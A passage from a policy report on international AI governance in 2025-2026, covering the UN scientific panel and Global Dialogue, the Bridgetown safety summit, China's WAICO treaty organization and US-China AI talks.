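The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus in August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said its members had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up on capacity building or on a meaningful part in AI governance. The United States did not force a vote on the resolution, although it forced one the same morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General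 Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later, at a Security Council debate on the eve of the dialogue's official launch, American officials publicly opposed it, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

### How the panel and the dialogue work

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and does not run its own tests. Three UN bodies (the International Telecommunication Union, the cultural organization UNESCO, and the UN's office for digital technology) examined more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Newsday names two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha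 Palmer, and two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on single subjects. Its members try to reach broad agreement, but nobody has to endorse every point. They can describe evidence that matters for policy but are not allowed to recommend a policy.

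The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart to the panel. Governments meet for two days with companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the panel presents its annual report (UN News, 2025). The two co-chairs, who for the first session were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary of where they heard agreement. Because governments do not negotiate the summary line by line, they avoid long disputes over wording, but none of them is committed to what it says.

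The panel can work until February 2029. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, when governments will also review the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion pointed out this mismatch. Unless the dialogue is renewed, the panel would continue for more than a year after that session with no dialogue at which to present its work.

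### The vote of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the 40 members, which should have been a formality. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China.

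Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to Newsday. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. She also said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

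Most speakers answered by defending the panel's purpose, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's demand for a fair role in AI governance. Spain's delegate said that AI needs frameworks "that no State can build by itself". China asked the panel to treat capacity building as a core issue. The EU and Britain supported the panel but stressed its independence, and Britain urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. Ukraine abstained because of one appointee, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov, citing his ties to a state-owned bank.

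The charge of overreach seems weak because the panel summarizes research and cannot regulate anyone, but American officials may have been thinking of what would come next. Guterres gave them some reason for this when he told the Geneva meeting that the panel would supply the evidence and the dialogue "must now give the world direction".

The fear of authoritarian influence has less support so far. Three of the 40 members are Chinese or Russian nationals, and the panel's first report warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture", a warning that an authoritarian government would be unlikely to request. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss. The UN has said how many candidates there were and which offices reviewed them, but this does not explain why these 40 were chosen. Tanner and colleagues list an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia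 Dignum and colleagues, published a week after the first report, whose title says that the report "does not establish its independence".

The vote did not stop the panel, but it showed that a large majority can do little about the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. The panel depends on what developers disclose, and most of the leading developers are American.

### What the panel found

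The panel released its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until it is conclusive. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be roughly three to eight times as long by the next annual report.

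The panel found that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, need independent assessment. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

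The panel also reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A safeguard may miss a local danger, such as an East African scam that uses mobile money and a regional language. More than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages now have the data and other foundations needed to include them in AI systems, but developers and testers cover only a small fraction.

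This finding supports universal membership on practical as well as moral grounds. Testers in California or Beijing are unlikely to find such faults because they don't know the languages or the scams, so a country that builds no models can contribute information that frontier developers lack. But the country needs trained people to collect that information, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

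The same is true of AI's benefits. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and thousands kept their sight because a care network already existed to treat them. The panel found that the same technology can affect countries differently. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, whereas Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages.

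Bengio went further than most government texts on catastrophic risk. In a statement released with the report, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users (United Nations (2026)). But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence. This protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree, but it leaves diplomats to work out what to do.

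The UN's scientific panel on AI produced its first report 21 months after states promised to create the panel in the Global Digital Compact, while the experts commissioned at the Bletchley summit produced theirs in six months. Most of the extra time went to negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members, since the scientists finished within five months of their appointment. Later reports should come faster now that the panel exists.

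### The Geneva dialogue

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He can hardly have been counting discussions at the UN, since all members could take part in the 2024 resolutions. His figure is close to that of his advisory body, which had found that 118 countries were in none of the main initiatives outside the UN. By either count, the dialogue included governments that the summits and the G7 had not.

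The United States also attended the dialogue, five months after calling it an overreach. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's speaker wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on AI divides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026)).

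Guterres asked for much more than the governments did. In his opening speech, available in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate their risks. He wanted humans to make the final decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. He also proposed a child safety pledge under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress with a person. He promised proposals for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. More than 20 states had already nominated centers for a training network. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the dialogue covers only civilian AI.

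The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI can help development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits, so sustained investment is needed to close them. The third is that developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

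No one in Geneva had much reason to oppose the four points. They include nothing about testing frontier models, limiting them or reporting accidents, although one of the four main sessions was about safety. Critics of universal forums predict this kind of result. But governments had asked for an exchange of views, and the co-chairs said they did not expect to eliminate differences.

Tanner and colleagues report mixed reactions from the Brookings discussion two weeks later. Some participants saw the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the talk had been abstract and the way forward unclear.

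Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-led the safety session, wanted the UN to use the time before the next meeting. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, and Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's technology minister. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they called for independent tests before new systems are released. They also complained that scientists and diplomats still worked separately, and asked for a formal route for the panel's evidence to reach the dialogue.

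They also proposed a common safety baseline drawn from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the G7 code and the promises companies made in Seoul. This would save time, but like-minded states and mostly Western companies wrote much of that material. Governments that had no part in it might object, which would be consistent with the second premise of the case for universal membership. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggested a trust fund to pay poorer delegations' costs so that more countries could take part. They also suggested that small groups of countries test different regulatory systems together, as financial regulators already do.

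### The Bridgetown summit

Concern about AI rose quickly that autumn. Several heads of AI companies publicly called for slower development. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. Guterres warned competitors against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)).

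On November 23, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes and universities took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. Before the meeting, the UN said that a senior diplomat would represent the United States and that it expected Chinese experts to attend. The UN planned no negotiated text and excluded military AI from the summit.

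Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A country can demand such terms without waiting for a treaty. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could give up that market with little loss. Many small states would have to demand the same terms together to have leverage.

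The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, despite its name, mainly requested money. It asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country some basic computing power. Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

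Safety and access proved compatible. Small states put frontier risk back at the top of the agenda, which suggests that a wide membership need not push it off. They still asked for investment in return for their attention. This seems reasonable, since a country cannot test a model or respond to an attack without trained staff and computers.

### Guterres's one-year appeal

Guterres asked member states at the summit to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The call he announced on behalf of the summit asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework. The deadline is therefore his own, and no government has accepted it by attending.

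He said the framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries that could not carry these out alone would get help. Gill said before the summit that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

Because the framework is voluntary, it is easier to accept but harder to enforce. Independent evaluators need access to a company's models, and the framework cannot require the company to give it. National law could require access, but American federal policy relies on developers' cooperation. Buyers could also insist on it. President Emmanuel Macron suggested in a video message that, before selling in a market, companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a separate declaration he had launched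 that month.

The first governments to respond were mostly those already in favor. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, welcomed the summit's attention to Finland and Norway's joint appeal for control of frontier models (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). By early December, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly signaled support for the one-year deadline. To do so, the United States would have to reverse the position that Kratsios took in New Delhi. China has usually backed a central role for the UN, but it has also founded its own organization, WAICO. AFP described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for the lead.

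A year is also short by UN standards. Member states spent eleven months on the terms of a panel and a dialogue that have no binding powers. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and states had not chosen his successor when he spoke. The New York dialogue in May 2027 is the obvious place to discuss a draft, but it lasts only two days and has no negotiated outcome, so it is poorly suited to finishing one.

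Guterres also asked countries to agree on common terms, make their evaluations comparable and learn from one another's serious accidents, and these parts could be ready in time. They resemble the written protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rated the safest area for rivals to cooperate on, and a group of willing states could draft them before the United States joined. But independent oversight of frontier models would achieve little without the participation of the American and Chinese companies that build them.

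## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Global South

Nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended, 29 states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN, at a ceremony in Shanghai that Guterres attended. China proposed the organization and hosts it. WAICO's main promise is to help developing countries obtain and use AI, which was also governments' top priority in their submissions to the UN. Its critics think it will tie those countries to Chinese technology and rules.

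### From an initiative to a treaty

Xi launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, writes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that two of the initiative's principles laid the groundwork for WAICO. One is respect for each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI. The other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN so that poorer countries can catch up.

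In 2024 China also issued an action plan for AI capacity building and sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolution on the same subject. China and Zambia chair a "Group of Friends" of some 80 countries and UN bodies, which holds seminars on capacity building (Basu, 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*).

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organization on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also presented a thirteen-point action plan covering safety, infrastructure and data standards, with the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance. Basu found that the proposal for the organization gave little administrative detail.

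Li's proposal came three weeks after BRICS leaders issued their own statement on AI. BRICS is a group of large developing economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and later admitted South Africa and others. Its leaders wanted AI governance to respect sovereignty and work through national regulation and the UN Charter. According to D'Auria, who reported on the summit for its Brazilian hosts, they also said that every country has a right to develop and use AI, whatever its level of development. BRICS foreign ministers again asked for wider access to AI resources at a meeting in New Delhi in May 2026 (The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*).

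Xi promoted the new organization to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025, and by June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping up preparations (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to the signing on July 16, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi called the organization "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

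### What the agreement requires

The agreement is a treaty, but it requires little of member states. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analyzed it article by article. The treaty's stated purposes are to make human-centered AI available to all, create a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing it, narrow the gap in access, and address risks together. The phrase "non-discriminatory environment" echoes China's 2024 resolution. WAICO can work only on civilian AI.

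The agreement's functions are more practical. WAICO is meant to match members that need AI products with members that supply them, coordinate training and research, and encourage open-source development. It is also supposed to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

A Council of the member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs at least two-thirds of the members present to make a decision, and it must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision can pass with two-thirds of the members present and voting. A minority of the membership could therefore take a decision if many governments stayed away. With the original 29 members, the quorum would be 20 and 14 votes could be enough; with 38 members, those numbers would rise to 26 and 18. China has no veto under these rules and could lose a vote.

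China may have more influence through funding. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept money from companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organization's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore lawfully pay for much of WAICO's work.

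The clearest duty Magliveras identifies is paying the annual contribution. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes any unpaid contributions. He mentions no duty to test a model, report an accident, admit inspectors or limit training. He thinks WAICO could later issue binding principles without a new treaty, but governments that joined to obtain technology may not want to bind themselves.

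The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, 2026, making China the first country to do so. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin with only three members, in which case two would form a quorum and the organization would amount to a bilateral arrangement. The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but a government that signed in July can still wait to see how it develops before ratifying.

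WAICO is legally independent of the UN, although its functions include promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Any state can apply to join. The Council can also admit non-member states and international organizations as observers, so the United States or the EU could follow WAICO's work without becoming a member.

Much about WAICO is still unclear. SESEC reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership after the signing. The agreement does not specify the powers of the Council's chair or how much each member will pay. Veronika Blablová notes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from the Slovak institute CEIAS, that little is known about WAICO's funding or specific projects.

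### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists 37 signatories. Several of the later ones, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on July 16, 2026 | Signed soon afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
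| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founders as countries of the Global South, a broad use of the term, since they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly by adding developing countries.

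The membership is politically mixed. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia have substantial ties with the United States, while Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus are under American sanctions. No close American ally in Europe or Asia has joined. Many large developing countries are also missing from SESEC's list, including India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Mexico, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. The Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, three sizable members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, are missing as well, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference and asked for help against online fraud and human trafficking.

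India is the most important absentee. It sent a mid-level delegation to the conference and is the only founding member of BRICS outside WAICO, according to India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*. Most explanations for its absence come from outside observers. India's World points to worries about Chinese influence over critical technology and to poor relations between India and China. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests similar motives and warns that India could be isolated as others write the rules.

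India does not seem to object to WAICO's stated aims. It accepted the BRICS statement, which included language on sovereignty and access, and a year later its junior foreign minister told the Geneva dialogue that India was committed to safe and inclusive AI (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). India appears willing to pursue those aims at the UN or in BRICS, but not in an organization based in Shanghai. The other absences are harder to interpret, because a government may have refused to join or may be waiting for a budget and a list of projects.

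### Why many governments put access first

The governments that joined were fairly open about their aims. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office and wanted WAICO to address the whole supply chain, starting with semiconductors. At a panel in Shanghai, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries must first be able to use the technology.

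There is a reasonable case for this order of priorities. Countries without frontier developers have little to restrain, and capacity building can be a condition of cooperation on safety, since a state without trained staff and computers cannot carry out its side of an agreement. Cooperation also depends on capacity building politically, because the Group of 77 has many votes in the General Assembly and keeps raising the subject.

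The main objection is that delay on safety may hurt these countries most, because they have few incident response teams and their languages get the weakest safeguards. Access to AI can also bring new dangers. CEIAS cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. A health ministry that adopts such a model takes on this weakness along with a useful tool.

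This objection supports pairing access with safety training, but it is a poor reason to withhold access, because companies and criminals in these countries can already download open-weight models whatever their governments decide. But China's announced program does not require countries that receive help to learn how to test models or to report accidents.

### The Chinese and American offers

In Shanghai, Xi promised that China would provide 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. He also promised that China would set up centers for applying AI with ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, BRICS and other regional groups, and deploy Mazu, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, in 30 countries.

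The training is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of the other 37 members if no one else received any. That could staff a small government testing team in each country if the courses taught testing. Mazu may do more immediate good, because its storm warnings are useful even to countries with no AI experts.

Open-weight models are a much larger part of what China offers. Users can adapt them to a local language and run them without paying the developer for each answer. Chatham House reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the last week of June 2026, 78 percent more than American models. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around for low prices, so its figures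 probably overstate China's share of all AI use. Still, some Indian start-ups develop a product on an American model and then switch to a Chinese one to save money.

Chinese officials promote these models alongside their diplomacy. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes a side room at a UN conference where dozens of Chinese officials and executives told ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and other countries how open-source AI could help their economies.

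The supply of free Chinese models may not last. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who contributed to the CEIAS collection, also says that companies that give away their models struggle to make money from them. A country would keep any model it had already downloaded, but might not get the next one. It would also need chips to run the model, and China is short of those itself. Computing power, which Cambodia specifically requested, is therefore what China is least able to provide.

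The United States has better chips than China and, by most measures, better models. Its officials want other countries to build on American technology at every level. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, told the New Delhi summit that this meant "from the bottom up", starting with semiconductors. American products are the stronger offer for a country that can afford them and obtain a license.

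The difficulty with American AI is getting permission to use it. In June 2026 Washington briefly restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, then lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. The November chip rule added license requirements for three WAICO members, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, although officials gave smuggling as the reason. But a minister in Jakarta comparing the two suppliers will see that China offers cheaper models with few conditions, while the United States changed its terms twice in six months. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that either country could shut off access overnight.

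Washington has also given up some of its ways of helping other countries build skills. Basu reports that the Trump administration left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity capacity, and cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff. The diplomatic part of the administration's AI Action Plan focuses mainly on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. American companies still offer alternatives to Chinese suppliers, such as Nvidia's open-weight model, Nemotron 3.5, which a government could adopt.

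### Wider participation or a Chinese-led bloc

Supporters see WAICO as a way for more countries to take part in governing AI. The agreement is open to every state, and small members have the same vote as China. Some signatories were probably among the 118 countries previously left out of all the main initiatives outside the UN.

WAICO members have also stayed in other AI governance groups. Indonesia and Kenya belong to the Friends Group that supports the G7's code of conduct, and Brazil is in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. These memberships are the best evidence so far that joining WAICO does not mean taking sides.

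Equal votes matter only if members use them. A strong sign of real participation would be the Council adopting a decision that China opposed, or changing a Chinese proposal in a way that disadvantaged Chinese companies. Participation would also be stronger if someone from outside China ran the Secretariat and if poorer members could decide how WAICO spends its money. None of this can happen before the agreement takes effect.

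Critics expect China to use WAICO to build support for its positions. Basu predicts that Beijing will form a common position in Shanghai and then take it to the UN. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China can use WAICO to train officials and set technical standards until state control of information seems normal. He expects members to then defend that approach in other forums, so China doesn't need WAICO to replace them.

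Cronin makes the most alarming version of the case in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*. He compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of foreign infrastructure projects, which he believes trapped countries in debt. He thinks Chinese models, training and standards could together make them dependent on Chinese technology.

The comparison with debt is weak for the models themselves. A country owes nothing for an open-weight model, can run it on its own computers and can replace it with another. It would have more trouble replacing a Chinese cloud service or retraining officials who had learned only Chinese systems. Chinese companies expect to benefit. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University thinks WAICO could give them a "first-mover advantage" in new markets, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand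 global influence*. He also warns of friction with Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

Some evidence already fits the critics' account. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, have called for closer coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" on AI (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). One of WAICO's functions is worded almost identically, which suggests Beijing is promoting one program through several bodies. The Shanghai conference has also become less Western. Elon Musk, Eric Schmidt and Henry Kissinger spoke there in earlier years, but Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, found none of the prominent Western speakers from earlier years at the 2026 meeting.

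To count as a bloc, though, members would have to act together when their interests differ. They might vote as a group at the UN on a position first agreed in Shanghai, adopt standards that shut out American products, or withdraw from Western-led forums. There is little sign of this yet. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, which has been out of date since the July signatures. But he still seems right that, after a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy, most developing countries deal with several powers and have not adopted Beijing's views wholesale. Blablová thinks WAICO is so far mostly a collection of projects that China was already running with individual countries.

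American policy could change this. In August, Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to ChinaTechNews.com. The letter was meant to prevent a pro-Beijing bloc, and it might lead some governments to leave WAICO to keep their access to American chips. But those that stayed would have fewer alternatives to Chinese technology and so more reason to vote with Beijing, which could help create such a bloc.

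A safety standard would be especially revealing because it would have to apply to Chinese companies, but WAICO has not set one. At the Shanghai conference, China proposed an initiative on how AI agents from different companies should recognize and work with one another. Such rules can help products connect, but they don't establish whether a model is dangerous. Guterres asked the same conference for something closer to a safety standard, with mutually recognized rules on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability.

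Resistance to jailbreaking would be a good place for WAICO to start, since its members are likely to use Chinese models heavily. The Council could write a test in members' own languages, publish the results and keep any model that fails off its matching platform. Members would gain a protection that few could obtain alone, and Chinese developers would be accepting a requirement that their government did not write. If WAICO instead adopted China's national standard, with its rules on political content, the critics would have a much stronger case.

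## Talks between the United States and China

The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel and has not joined WAICO, but in 2026 it agreed to discuss AI directly with China. So far the two governments have committed to holding a dialogue on risks and benefits and to setting up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither commitment limits what a company may build. By early December the governments had not said publicly which incidents would count or who would answer a warning.

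### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials held only one session, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance. The two sides published separate accounts and no joint statement.

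Biden and Xi agreed that November to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control, but their officials did not meet again on AI. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) describes a two-year halt in official talks on AI safety. Trump returned to office during that halt, and in February 2026 Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

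Three months later, in Beijing, Trump and Xi discussed AI safety and agreed to start official talks. The first session did not take place until September.

### The September talks and the Washington summit

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Bessent used the meetings to work on an incident channel, according to Berkowitz. China's Commerce Ministry announced that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, had held their first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place under the trade consultation mechanism and that the ministry planned to handle the follow-up there too.

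The trade setting has an advantage over Geneva, because Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who met there. But Thorbecke had warned two weeks earlier that the two countries must keep the talks apart from their economic contest, writing that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Their trade truce expires in January 2027, and if they don't renew it, Bessent and He will be arguing about tariffs and AI at the same time.

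Trump lowered expectations on September 24, the day of his main meeting with Xi. He said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Xi's published remarks to Trump proposed more dialogue and joint work against malicious use, and neither would slow development.

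The White House published the results late on Friday, September 25, and China's State Council followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
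| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Both governments therefore confirm the dialogue, its purpose and the channel. Only the White House claims that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing's text the next day used "AI" throughout. China's state news agency used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's in its coverage of the leaders' November meeting.

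Because the two sides use different names, an official could take "SI incident" in the narrower sense during an emergency and not send a warning. A shared list of examples would prevent this, whatever each side calls the technology.

The American and Chinese dates also differ slightly. An October meeting would have fit only the American one, while a November meeting would have fit both on an ordinary reading.

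### Shenzhen and the November session

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Testing appears in neither of the September passages on AI, so it is an American expectation that Beijing has not confirmed in the same terms. Bessent said Trump himself had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

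Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump then told NBC that they favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance. On the same day he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention guardrails. A day later, Bessent gave the only specific detail, saying the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in major military decisions. Neither government publicly explained what "guardrails" meant for civilian models or named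 a test, a limit or a banned use.

There is also no public evidence that either government sent a delegation to a separate November session of the dialogue, in Shenzhen or in the two weeks after the summit there. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, and either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met privately. If they did not, both governments missed their own date within ten weeks of setting it.

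Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The plan could give the AI talks a timetable, although Xinhua did not list AI as part of it.

### Why Washington agreed to talk

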